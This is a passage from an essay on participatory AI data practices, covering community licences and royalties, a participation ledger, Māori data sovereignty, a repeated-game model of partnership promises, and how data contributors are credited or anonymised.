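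The case for tiering licence terms by location is that equal terms don't help everyone equally. A start-up in Lagos and a large company in California can both download a free dataset, but the Californian company has far more computing power to profit from it. But location is a rough test of need. The large company could open an office in Nairobi, or a university in Ghana could share the data with a wealthy foreign partner. The licence has to cover affiliates and onward sharing, or the higher tier will be easy to avoid.

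The Esethu Framework, which Jenalea Rajab and colleagues published in 2025, includes a licence meant to bring money back to language communities so that they can keep creating data. As a proof of concept, the team applied it to a collection of speech from native speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language. This showed that a team could record and release speech on such terms, but finding companies that will pay for it year after year is much harder. Until licensees pay regularly, these arrangements give African contributors better rights but an uncertain income.

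### Karya and the Mozilla Data Collective

Karya, an Indian non-profit, promised its workers the proceeds from any resale of data they had created, on top of their hourly pay (Perrigo, *Time*, 2023). The wage doesn't depend on a resale, so workers carry little risk.

The Mozilla Data Collective leaves more of the terms to contributors. This marketplace for AI data opened in November 2025 and grew partly out of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, to which more than half a million people have contributed in hundreds of languages. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that after generative AI became popular, some contributing communities began asking who benefited when large AI companies used open data. Others still wanted to give their recordings to everyone.

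The collective accommodates both groups. Contributors can share data openly, ask for attribution, allow only research or educational use, restrict access by region or seek payment. By June 2026 it was operating with licences and policies for these choices. Contributors who seek payment can set a price, but they earn money only if someone buys the data. An organisation that sells data from hundreds of contributors must also decide how to divide the money.

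### The participation ledger

Most of these schemes share money according to who supplied the data, so they give little to a participant whose contribution was a good objection. In February 2026, Rashid Mushkani, who compiled the atlas of participatory projects, proposed a way to credit such participants. His paper *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* describes a participation ledger, a set of linked computer records that connects what people contributed to what developers changed. His main example is a workshop about a waterfront promenade.

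1. Participants notice that an image generator leaves out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A steward, such as a facilitator or a community organisation, records the prompt and the reason for the concern. The entry also states the contributors' roles, what they have consented to, how long the project may keep the record and what they receive for it.
2. The developers alter the system and link their change to that entry.
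3. They attach a test, which consists of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that participants wrote. Anyone with access can run it again on a later version.
4. The first version passes, and the ledger records the result. A later version fails.
5. The steward issues a voucher that pauses image generation within the organisation until the developers fix the fault and the test passes.
6. The ledger assigns a credit to the people whose concern produced the test.

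An organisation can award a credit when a fault is caught, when a repair is completed, or when a scheduled evaluation relies on contributed material. If it pays only for caught faults, participants earn nothing for a test that developers take care to keep passing, even though that test may be doing the most good.

Each organisation that adopts the ledger decides how much cash a credit is worth. If a city paid $100 for each credit and five people had raised the concern, each person would receive $20 each time. If the city set the value at zero, it would pay them nothing, even though the ledger recorded their influence in full.

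Contributors can appear under pseudonyms, and credits can also go to a steward organisation or a whole workshop group. In the sample entry, a resident called P12 receives an honorarium of C$50. Whoever pays her still has to know who she is, and in a workshop of 29 people the others may recognise her complaint. Mushkani warns that an organisation could use such records to track people or punish dissent.

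The ledger is designed so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. This stops an organisation from quietly removing an awkward complaint, but it also complicates the right to withdraw, because it makes participants' own records harder to remove. Mushkani's partial solution is to keep sensitive material elsewhere, under controlled access, and put only a digital fingerprint of it in the ledger.

So far the tests have been modest. Mushkani confirmed that sample entries fit a format that software can check, and he compared the public documents of four urban AI projects with the information a ledger would need. Only one of the four stated its compensation terms. He had worked on most of these projects, so he knew them well, but four related projects are a narrow sample. The paper reports no deployment, and its interviews with procurement staff, community stewards and engineers are still only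 planned. The most important open question is whether a city would let a steward switch off its software.

### Who may speak for a community

All these arrangements need someone to sign for a group whose members may disagree. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi from one region, but people speak Māori throughout New Zealand, and 84 per cent of the five iwi's own members live outside the Far North. Other organisations work on the language too. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) describes a collaboration between Google and the Māori Language Commission, a public body. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (Eley, 2026) covers the university's project.

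Some Māori technologists are wary of arrangements with large companies. In November 2026, Amber Craig warned that value leaves the community when people keep giving data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). A driver tired of hearing Māori place names mispronounced may still welcome Google's improvement, and neither that driver nor Craig can decide the matter for every Māori speaker.

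It is easier to establish who has authority over particular recordings than who speaks for a language. An elder's family and her tribe may each have a say over an interview she gave, and an organiser can ask both. But a tribal council's approval may not be enough because, as Dalal and colleagues note, some Indigenous communities share certain material only with people who have the right relationship to it. Kukutai describes digital labels that state a community's conditions for using cultural or biological data, including one for data that several communities have rights to.

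Control by a community's leaders can also be unfair to its members. Leaders who run a fund without publishing its accounts could take from contributors much as a company would. Disagreement over who represents a community is a reason to keep its representatives' mandate narrow and renewable, and to let individuals withhold their own recordings. The company has an even weaker claim to speak for the community, so such disagreement doesn't justify letting it decide.

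### Scraping and weak enforcement

A licence binds the people who accept it, but a company that copies recordings from a public website may never see the conditions, or may think it can ignore them. Husband (2026) writes in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* that AI companies were reported in June 2026 to have used well-known Australian and New Zealand songs without permission. Te Hiku has made a related complaint about Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* introduces the critique, whose title calls Whisper a case study in colonisation.

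Communities often lack the legal rights that a licence would enforce. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes this problem in a project, begun in 2008, to write licences for traditional knowledge. Its partner communities were mostly concerned with heritage material whose copyright they didn't hold. Museums and researchers can learn what a community wants from the project's labels for traditional knowledge, but the labels have no legal force. Kukutai adds that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

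Holding data privately protects it better than publishing it with conditions. Te Hiku can refuse access to its software, and a developer who breaks the signed agreement is in breach of contract. But storing data with an ordinary hosting service can give rights away. Te Hiku noted in 2022 that Google's terms let the company create new works from material people upload to its services, which might include training AI. This is one reason Te Hiku built its own platforms.

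Scraping also lowers the price contributors can ask. Few companies will pay $50,000 for speech data if they can get nearly the same data from the web for free. The Mozilla Data Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, argues that good models need clean data with context and consent, which scraping doesn't provide. She has an interest in saying so, but she is probably right about languages with little material online. Royalties are therefore more realistic for new recordings that no one else holds than for songs that have been on the web for twenty years.

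### Open data

Scientists have good reasons to want open data, because it lets others check results and correct errors, and lets a student with no budget build something useful. Te Hiku's restriction on building Māori collections could hinder a small Māori start-up as well as a foreign company, unless Te Hiku consents. Licence conditions are also hard to combine, and a researcher who merges twenty datasets under twenty different licences may find that no use satisfies them all.

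Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so releasing everything would mainly help those who are already ahead. This is a good argument against automatic openness, but a weaker one against granting requests from people who share the community's aims and can't afford a lawyer. A quick, free approval process would matter more to them than the wording of the licence.

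When public money funds a project, as NZ$13 million did for Papa Reo, it is reasonable for the public to get working tools and published methods without also getting every recording of community members. Taxpayers might expect open data, but Māori are taxpayers too, and the government that paid for Papa Reo had suppressed their language for decades. Communities that prefer full openness, as some Common Voice contributors do, should be free to choose it.

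### Tracing value to a contribution

If each person's share depends on her effect on a model, someone has to measure that effect. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages how much a contributor adds when she joins every possible combination of the others. Three contributors form eight combinations, counting the empty one. With 500 contributors there are 2<sup>500</sup>, a number with 151 digits, and in principle each combination would need its own trained model. Researchers can estimate the result from a sample of combinations, but a contributor has little chance of checking the estimate that decides her pay.

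The ledger avoids this calculation by recording what developers say they changed and why. This takes much less work, but it lets developers leave out contributions they would rather not credit. Mushkani suggests that stewards co-sign changes, or block any release that lacks the required links and tests.

A collective share doesn't require measuring individual effects. If a company licenses the whole speech collection for $50,000, contributors need to know only about the license and what the company paid. They can then divide their $15,000 share by a rule they understand, such as equal shares or hours recorded. Someone with an unusually valuable dialect may get less than her recordings added, so any argument for a different rule is best made before the first sale.

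## Long-term relationships and how they end

A royalty or a veto is useful to a community only if the organiser honours it, perhaps years after the people who negotiated it have changed jobs. Few communities can afford to sue over a broken promise, so they depend largely on the organiser having its own reasons to keep its word, and a lasting relationship can provide some.

A long-term relationship can also let an organiser ask what a community needs before choosing a project. One person Lin and colleagues interviewed dreamed of research institutes that would "come to us first", instead of arriving with a tool and looking for somewhere to use it.

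Participants who stay involved can find out whether the organiser did what it said it would. Someone who reports a fault at a workshop and returns six months later can check whether the developers fixed it, which she would probably never learn if she attended only once. If they ignored her report, she can decline to help next time, and an organiser that needs her help has to take that into account.

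### A promise as a repeated game

Game theorists study this kind of leverage with repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. In an example with invented numbers, a community supplies a company with new recordings each year, and the company promises to ask before putting them to a new use. The company gains 6 a year if it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise by selling the recordings to a buyer the community would have refused, it gains 10 that year. The community then stops cooperating, and the company is left with poorer data worth 2 a year.

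Whether breaking the promise pays depends on how much the company cares about later years. Economists express this as a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1. A gain of 1 next year is worth *d* today, a gain of 1 the year after is worth *d*², and so on. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 6 + 6*d* + 6*d*² + …, which adds up to 6/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 10 now and 2 in each later year, or 10 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when

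6/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8*d*, so *d* must be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

If the company can easily find another community, it still gets 5 in each year after the breach, and the threshold rises to (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. A company with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore breach its agreement with this community but keep its agreement with the first.

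| Value to a company with *d* = 0.7 | Community is hard to replace | Community is easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the promise | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Breaking the promise | 14.7 | 21.7 |

The discount factor also includes the probability that there will be another round. A university team might value next year's gain at 0.95 of this year's but have only an even chance of funding for another year. Its discount factor is then 0.475, which is too low to protect even the community that is hard to replace. Short grants can therefore lead an organiser with patient staff to act as if it were impatient.

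Publicity, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If there is an even chance that other communities hear about the breach and refuse to work with the company, its later years are worth 3.5 on average instead of 5, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.62. This is a good reason to support a proposal by Sloane and colleagues for a searchable database of design failures, including failures of participation. They meant it mainly to help designers learn from each other, but communities could also use it to check an organiser's record.

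The game shows when an organiser will keep a promise, but the promise may still be a bad one. The 6 is the company's gain, and the community's share could be any amount that makes cooperating better than walking away. If the community gains 1 a year and has no other offers, a far-sighted company could keep an exploitative bargain for decades.

The community's threat to stop cooperating also fails when both sides know which round is the last. In that round, the company can take 10 instead of 6 because it has no future cooperation to lose. A community that foresees this will refuse to take part in the last round, so the company has no future cooperation to lose in the round before either. By the same reasoning, cooperation can unravel back to the first round. Few people reason that far ahead, but the community is still most at risk at the end of a project and needs other protection then.

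Research on health partnerships emphasizes trust more than threats. *REConnect* (2025) cites a study by Jagosh and colleagues, who found that sustained partnerships between researchers and communities produced results mainly through trust, which grew through repeated, reciprocal engagement. Trust can keep a partnership going through a bad year that would end one based only on self-interest. It can also lead people to stop checking, so a community that trusts its partner still needs to see what the partner does.

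### Researchers who publish and leave

Academic AI projects often run on short-term funding. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed recruitment in 37 AI projects, asked five researchers what had become of their collaborations. One said community groups had made clear they would not accept researchers who parachute in, produce their research and leave. Another said little funding was available for maintaining systems.

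Three of the five researchers said that the algorithms they had built for non-profits were no longer in use. In some cases the researchers had finished the project and moved to other universities. In others the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Another collaboration broke down just before deployment, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher thought that inviting the non-profit to many more meetings, including the technical ones, might have helped.

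Kim and colleagues did not interview community partners, and they say later studies should. The complaint about parachuting is therefore one researcher's report of what communities said. Three abandoned tools across five interviews also can't show how often tools are abandoned in general, especially because the interviewers chose people they already knew. But researchers have little reason to invent their own failures, so the accounts are believable within these limits.

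A community can benefit from a project even when the tool goes out of use. One non-profit decided against using an algorithm day to day, but the research helped it with important administrative tasks. Other partners received funding, gained standing with governments or learned more about AI. Any of these could be a fair return if the partner had wanted it, but an organiser that had failed to deliver the tool it promised would also point to these benefits.

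Researchers' careers depend on producing new technical work, and maintaining an old system seldom counts. One interviewee questioned how much time to spend on social projects that might not use a researcher's technical expertise. At a workshop described in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024), participants noted that researchers seemed to value their community partners more when setting a project up than while carrying it out. One reason may be that researchers need the community's name on a grant application and need the community less after winning the money. The participants urged funders to give resources directly to community collaborators, which would make them less dependent on the researchers' continued interest.

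A researcher may also have to deal with the consequences of someone else's departure. An interviewee told Kim and colleagues that "you're always working in the wake of" what the university has done to a community. Kim and colleagues cite work by Sum and colleagues (2025) on how exploitative relations between a university and its neighbours affect researchers' partnerships with local organisations. Sum and colleagues ask universities to reinvest in these communities, and ask individual researchers to build lasting relationships. A university can promise ten years of support, which a researcher on a two-year contract can't do.

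### What community organisations report

Lin and colleagues interviewed 16 people on the other side of these partnerships, who had worked on 14 projects. Only two had reached deployment by the time of the interviews, between August and October 2023. Some projects were still running, so the count may since have risen. The sample probably favours success, though, because the researchers looked for organisations through public websites and reports, where well-funded projects are easier to find.

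One organisation proposed several ideas to a technology company offering a grant. The company chose one that wasn't the organisation's priority and paid for three months of help from a student team. The students' model led to a publication, but the organisation never used the model. Another organisation measured grass at about a thousand points to train software to judge the quality of grassland from satellite and similar data. Technical support stopped when the funding ended after a year, and the software was never deployed.

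Community organisations had initiated seven of the fourteen projects. Two of these succeeded, a chatbot for farmers and a platform for detecting election misinformation, and the other five didn't reach deployment. None of the seven projects that began in other ways reached deployment either. Starting a project gives an organisation more say over the problem, but the numbers are far too small to separate the effect of that from the effects of money, staff or an easier task.

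Many interviewees responded to disappointment by lowering their expectations, which is a problem for the repeated-game argument because it relies on disappointed partners withdrawing. People who had hoped for a working product came to value what they had learned, or the publicity, which could help with their next funding application. Some of them had probably changed their minds sincerely. But an organisation that has to be grateful for publicity is in no position to punish a partner, and the partner may well know this.

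### Agreeing how it will end

Researchers and communities should agree on how a partnership will end while they still need each other, because goodwill may be least reliable at the end. Bondi and colleagues recommend establishing the partnership's norms, expected length, and benefits and risks for everyone at the beginning. They would let designers and other stakeholders end it, as well as the community's representatives. The research team should also discuss what would make it stop working on the project, such as finding that the problem requires methods the team doesn't know.

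Giving researchers and communities the same right to leave can still affect them unequally. If the researchers leave after a year, they may already have a paper, while the organisation that measured grass for the project has a thousand measurements and no software. A notice period would help, as would requiring organisers who leave early to hand over whatever exists first. The community's right to end the project should be unconditional, because its members may have to live with the system.

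Bondi and colleagues also suggest deploying a system in steps. They compare this with test routes for self-driving cars in Germany, where the authorities set limits on autonomy and relax them as the cars meet certain criteria. A community that begins with one clinic or village can still stop without much disruption, which becomes much harder once thousands of people use the system. An interviewee involved in the farmers' chatbot warned Lin and colleagues that offering a system to people in dire situations, such as disasters, creates an expectation of rescue. If the organisation can't meet it, "you can do more harm than good". An exit plan should therefore include telling users when the service will stop and where they can go instead.

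If a tool will stay in use, the handover has to give someone at the community organisation the code, passwords, trained model, data, instructions for updating the tool and the legal right to update it. The agreement should also say whether the departing organiser may keep using the data. Research partnerships don't always cover these points. *REConnect* cites a health informatics study in which Unertl and colleagues found that the usual principles for research with communities did not address who owns the resulting technology or how partners acquire the skills to run it.

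The organisation behind the farmers' chatbot had insisted on training for its staff, and it kept the chatbot running after its university partner left. Simpler technology can also help an organisation continue without its partner. The misinformation platform used linear regression, a basic statistical method, instead of an advanced AI tool that would have required highly trained analysts. A university might find linear regression too ordinary to publish, which is one more reason to let the community organisation choose the method.

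Maintenance also needs a budget. Suppose a small tool costs $100 a month to host and needs four hours of developer time a month at $60 an hour. That comes to $4,080 a year, or $12,240 over three years, which is small compared with most research grants but large for a volunteer group. If nobody sets the money aside before the grant ends, the group receives a tool it can't afford to maintain.

A funder can make the organiser less likely to break a promise in the last round by holding back part of its money until the community confirms the handover. In the invented game, breaking that promise gains the company 4, so withholding more than 4 would remove the incentive. This also works for a single short project. A community that wants one afternoon's help from a company doesn't need a ten-year relationship if the company pays in advance and puts its other promises in a contract.

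### When a long relationship hurts the community

Communities can come to depend on a long-term partner. *Research systems exploitation* (Cuello, Castillo and Elkins, 2025) describes the problem from inside NC FIELD, a community organisation in North Carolina. Declining a request for help from an agency or university can damage the organisation's reputation, and Cuello writes that the pressure is often greater when a contract or subgrant is already in place. This is one organisation's argument and isn't about AI, but it contradicts the hope that repeated dealings make refusal easier. A group that would lose its outreach funding by refusing to share data can't bargain by threatening to refuse.

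A university's prestige can make a community group depend on it even without a contract. A non-profit in New Zealand told Lin and colleagues that it had considered letting its university partner lead a funding application, because universities usually won. In a later round, the funder required the non-profit to collaborate with another organisation to get any money, and that partnership failed. Separate contracts for separate work would let a group leave an AI project without losing its other income. Funding the group directly would help more, because it could then change partners.

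Long relationships can also produce more research without giving the community more in return. One researcher whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said a benefit of lasting partnerships was the chance to write several papers instead of building a single application. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Toward equitable collaboration*, which introduces a study of 15 research partnerships, notes that a project can attend to trust and good communication and still favour the university researchers' labour over their partners'. A long partnership isn't necessarily a fair one, since the community may have stayed only because it never had a better offer.

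Organisers with satisfactory partners also have less reason to look for new ones. All five researchers relied heavily on personal networks, and one knew of a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Another deliberately contacted strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". An organiser can keep an old partnership and still reserve some places and money for groups it doesn't know. It can also give each partnership a fixed term, so that both sides have to decide whether to renew.

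Long-term relationships also take a lot of work. A two-hour meeting every month for five years adds up to 120 hours, not counting reading and travel. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed also cleaned data, managed projects and wrote funding applications. One worked on a phone service for mothers. Many of the mothers were reluctant to give their numbers because of scams, so staff had to win their trust through conversations. Payment can compensate people for these hours, but it doesn't give a small organisation more staff.

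A relationship can last without constant activity. One researcher described senior academics who stay in touch with non-profits for years and match students to problems as they arise. The non-profit doesn't have to find and vet a new university each time, although it may have to explain its work to a new student every year. Partners could also agree on quiet periods in which the organiser sends news without asking for anything.

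### Partnership and scale

Long-term relationships take time with each community, which conflicts with technology companies' wish to enter new markets at little extra cost. Sloane and colleagues argue that early participants' influence is diluted once a product reaches people whom nobody consulted. They recommend a separate budget for further participation as a product spreads, because partnerships need constant upkeep and are hard to scale.

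*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) counts this conflict among the practical demands on participatory AI, at a time when both regulators and campaigners want affected communities to have a central role. Meg Young is optimistic about resolving it. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, she acknowledges that firms and governments tend to centralise decisions and deploy a single system everywhere, but she thinks communities can direct development towards problems people really have. *Against Scale* (2020) is more radical, drawing on mutual aid networks to argue that undoing social inequality requires solutions that resist thinking in terms of scale.

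Cost is only part of the difficulty. If a company spent 100 staff hours a year on its relationship with each of fifty communities, the total would be 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, which a large technology company could easily afford. Building one model that did what all fifty communities wanted would be much harder. Young's argument is a good reason for companies to listen, but it doesn't show how they could follow contradictory advice.

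Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call the resulting limit a "participatory ceiling". They reviewed how companies and researchers had invited outsiders to influence foundation models. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers, and developers trained the model to prefer the kind the workers chose. In a project by the AI company Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. The company kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. Outside experts also tried to provoke faults in models. In most of these efforts, participants supplied opinions or findings, and the developers decided what to do with them.

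Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. First, the companies that own the models have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and generally deny liability for what others do with their products. Second, a foundation model is supposed to work for everyone, so its developers ask people for general principles, and this would be true even if a university or a government owned the model. A teacher can say whether a particular tutoring program would suit her class, but it is much harder for her to say whether respect should come before clarity in every conversation a model has.

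Their proposal is to add places where participation can be more specific. They borrow its terms from carpentry.

- **The foundation** is the general model, which the developer maintains.
- **The subfloor** holds shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. A non-profit, a union or a local government could run it.
- **The surface** is a particular use, such as a tool in one hospital.

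In their first example, doctors want software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It might make mistakes with some accents or repeat stereotypes about some patients. A single clinic has too little data to check for these problems properly. At the subfloor, patient groups could pool recordings in many dialects, improve a shared speech model and test it for the errors they fear most. Each hospital would then use that work and decide with its patients and staff whether to use the tool.

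A subfloor could also put pressure on the developer underneath. In another example, newspapers and writers license their work together and demand that AI companies remove unlicensed copies from their training data. In the repeated game, bargaining together makes communities harder to replace. A company that breaks its promise to one group of writers can usually go to another, but if the groups bargain together, it loses all of them. The threshold for keeping the promise then falls back from 0.8 towards 0.5.

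The three cases in the paper are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that the layers make it harder to assign blame. If the hospital's software leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, the fault could lie with the general model, the shared speech model or the hospital's own settings, and each operator could blame the others. A subfloor for something as broad as the English language might become another distant central authority. The patient groups best able to run a subfloor for health care are probably those that researchers already call most often, and the proposal would add looking after a speech model to their workload.

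## Naming, thanking and protecting contributors

Recognition means publicly and accurately attributing a contribution to the people who made it, in a form they accept. A patient group might maintain a shared speech model for years and receive a fair fee, but still lack recognition because the hospitals' publications never mention it. Data workers have begun to demand recognition alongside better pay. In late November 2026, more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, an international network of data workers, researchers and activists. Workers there asked for more visibility, as Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. One American data worker objected to the common belief that data workers have little education, since many hold degrees.

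### Recognition and money

The philosopher Axel Honneth holds that people need three kinds of recognition to value themselves. Love gives them self-confidence, equal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for their achievements gives them self-esteem. Esteem matters most here because it comes from experiencing oneself as "a valued contributor to shared projects", in the words of the *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition*.

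Fraser (1996), in *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, treats recognition as a matter of justice, so a participant who gets no credit can have a complaint even if they don't mind. On Honneth's account, that complaint depends partly on psychology, so a thick-skinned participant might seem to have none. For Fraser, the wrong lies in institutional habits that stop some people from taking part in social life as equals. Research has such a habit if it treats an engineer's suggestion as an idea and a patient's as data. Fraser doesn't think everyone has a right to esteem, only to a fair chance of earning it. An organiser therefore needn't praise a useless suggestion, but should credit useful ones by the same rule whoever makes them.

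Fraser distinguishes recognition from redistribution, the fairer sharing of resources, and argues that justice requires both. Honneth replies that pay expresses esteem for what someone achieves, so an unfairly low wage is also a failure of recognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, Fraser answers that much economic injustice comes from how capitalism works. A data-work firm may respect its labellers as much as before and still cut their pay because a rival has cut prices.

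Two invented cases test the distinction. In the first, a company pays a Deaf consultant $100 an hour to find faults in its captioning software. She devises a test that the company adopts, and its head of engineering presents the test at a conference as his team's work. A higher fee wouldn't correct the audience's mistake or help her show the next client what she can do. She could have sold the credit, as ghostwriters do, but nobody asked her to. A sale would have settled her own claim, but the audience would still believe that hearing engineers had solved the problem, and might not think of hiring a Deaf expert for the next one.

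In the second case, a volunteer spends 200 hours improving a translation tool for her language. The company names a feature after her and invites her on stage, but doesn't pay her for the work, which would have cost $4,000 at $20 an hour. The publicity may bring her paid work later, but the company wouldn't expect its engineers to work for that chance. Honneth could say that she also lacks recognition, because the company pays the people it takes seriously. Even if he is right, the remedies aren't interchangeable, because she needs payment and the consultant needs a correction.

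### Forms of credit short of authorship

Organisers can credit participants in several ways without listing them as authors.

| Form of credit | What it can give someone outside academia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks in a paper's acknowledgements | A line to show a funder or employer | Few people read it, and it seldom explains what she did |
| A quotation under her name | Public evidence of her expertise | The organiser chooses the quotation and its context |
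| An entry in the documentation of a dataset or model | A lasting record of her role | Mostly developers read it |
| Credit in talks and the press | Attention from clients, neighbours and employers | It is hard to correct or take back |
| Credit to a group | Help with the group's fundraising, and some cover for its members | No member can prove her own part |

Some people outside universities have a practical use for being credited in research. Zong (2025), in *Using Real Names of Disabled Participant-Contributors to Practice Citational Justice in Accessibility*, cites the anthropologist Erica Weiss, whose interviewees told her they could send what she wrote about them to potential donors. He also cites Liz Jackson, a disability scholar without a university post, who has argued that credit for ideas can help someone win grants or book deals. Others take part for the fee or out of curiosity,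 as Zong's colleague Daniel Hajas points out, and may not care about being credited.

Credit is more useful when it describes the work. A client learns more from "Tested the captions and wrote the list of faults" than from a name among forty others. Many journals use a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT, but it fits design work badly. In *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) asked 21 researchers to apply it to their own recent papers. CRediT has no role for designing something or commenting on a design, so many of them had to record this work under headings such as "software". A workshop participant would probably have the same difficulty, so it is better to describe her contribution in ordinary words.

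### Why researchers hide names

A university's ethics procedures may assume that participants will be anonymous. Zong takes two reasons for this convention from the anthropologist Carole McGranahan. The first is that people may face harassment, or speak less frankly, if others can identify them. The second is that a pseudonym makes one person's experience look more like evidence about a group. The second reason is much weaker, because "Participant 4" is no more typical of blind people than the same person under her own name.

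*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) follows the convention and identifies focus group members by codes such as FG1. This is sensible for workers discussing their pay, because their employers might read the results. It would be less suitable for an expert who explained how to fix the researchers' software, because a code would prevent the expert from being credited by name.

Anonymity also often protects people less than they expect. Mechanical Turk gives researchers a 14-digit code for each worker, linked to an account containing the worker's name, email address and bank details. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) therefore classes the code as identifiable private information and suggests storing a substitute that nobody can trace back to it. In a small community, a good story can identify someone as surely as a name. People who could harm a participant may then recognise her, even though potential employers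 don't.

Ethics boards can approve real names in some cases, though Zong notes that some researchers don't know this. Aalto University's consent template (2026) has an optional clause for participants who make creative works during a study. They can ask for credit under their official name, an artist name or another pseudonym, or remain anonymous. The clause covers only works protected by copyright, so it could apply to a participant's drawing of a better screen layout but not to a spoken description of the same layout.

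### The case for using names

Zong, who is sighted, designs tools that let blind people explore data. His research needs participants who are blind, expert with screen readers and used to working with data. Few people meet all three criteria, so he often returns to the same ones. He argues that hiding their names erases their intellectual work and leaves a false record of where the field's ideas came from. Naming participants can also make researchers more careful, because someone quoted by name can publicly object.

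Zong tried this in a study of Umwelt, an editor for presenting data as charts, sound and text. Five expert users each spent three hours on the evaluation. With his ethics board's permission, he asked each separately whether he could put their names to their quotations, and all five agreed.

Five experts, most of whom already knew the researcher, can't show what disabled participants in general would choose. Some participants may also find it awkward to refuse a researcher who might invite them to the next paid study. But Zong's argument requires only that some participants want credit and that a researcher who never asks will deny it to them. He limits his proposal to low-risk research and says researchers should consider payment whether or not they name participants.

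### What naming can cost

Many data workers sign agreements that forbid them to talk about their jobs, and employers who find their names in a report can dismiss or sue them. Being quoted by name can also damage the career of someone who speaks for an organisation.

A credit can reveal private information about a contributor. If an organiser thanks a woman by name as one of "our testers with bipolar disorder", a future landlord can find out about her illness from a search engine. Solen and colleagues cite a similar danger in mandatory positionality statements, which can force authors to disclose a stigmatised part of their identity when they describe how their background bears on their research. An organiser can reduce the risk by asking separately for permission to publish the name and the description. The tester may be happy for the public to know that she tested the app, but not why the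 organiser chose her.

A list of names can also expose someone who isn't on it. If colleagues know that six people sat on a panel and the report thanks five, they can work out who the sixth was. It might be better to thank the panel under a group name, unless the other five care strongly about individual credit.

Participants can't judge these risks well at the first workshop, because they don't yet know what the organiser will find or how it will use their words. A woman who agrees to be quoted by name may later find the quotation beside a conclusion she rejects, or learn that the police have bought the system.

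Even researchers who answer questions about credit can be nervous about being identified. Solen et al. left quotations unlabelled because some participants were very worried that colleagues would recognise them. The exception was Willett, a participant who later joined the team as an author and whose survey answers appear under his name.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

The Data Workers' Inquiry is a research project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. It grew out of its leader Miceli's discomfort with her earlier research. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she had published papers, won awards and built a career on data workers' stories, while their working conditions stayed the same.

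*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that engaged 25 data workers from ten countries as "community researchers" between 2023 and 2025. The workers chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues and presented the results in whatever form they liked, including comics, podcasts and films. They earned €35 an hour, or €1,750 to €2,450 for the expected 50 to 70 hours. This rate was the wage of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany and the most the organisers could afford. Each inquiry also had a budget for paying interviewees and helpers such as illustrators.

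The Data Workers' Inquiry publishes each work under its maker's name unless she prefers anonymity, which reverses the usual default. Its website lists full names beside single names such as Ruba and entries by "Anonymous Workers". The works come with suggested citations, so readers can cite Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, as they would any other author, and can also cite an anonymous podcast. Anyone may reuse the works with credit under their licence, so journalists can draw on them without asking a worker for another painful interview.

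Three moderators of Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany made a podcast while still working for the contractor Telus Digital. They had signed strict confidentiality agreements but decided to name Telus and Meta. They used pseudonyms to protect themselves, and spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. The producers distorted their voices, and lawyers reviewed the podcast before its release.

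By contrast, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, put her own name to an animated film about her work for several online platforms, but she and her peers decided not to name the platforms. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator in Nairobi, published a zine under her own name about migrant women at the contractor Sama. In these cases, the people who still depended on the work named either themselves or the companies, and only the former employee named both. Besides offering a pseudonym, an organiser can therefore let contributors change what a work reveals about others, which may make it safer for them to sign it.

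Protection still meant somewhat less recognition for the German moderators. Fuentes Anaya testified at the European Parliament in person, whereas Miceli read out the moderators' letter for them. Protection also required money for lawyers and sound production, and the project paid for a trauma therapist, whom Miceli wishes she had brought in earlier. A project without such resources should be careful about promising people that they can speak safely.

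This evidence comes mainly from the organisers, who don't report a separate assessment of how the workers felt about their credit. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology*, the project also recruited only people already active in unions, works councils or similar groups. Such people probably understand the risks better, and have more support, than someone labelling pictures alone at home. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that being visible without consequences is a privilege. Crediting the workers as authors also had a drawback for the organisers, because other academics asked them what they had contributed.

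### Credit that implies endorsement

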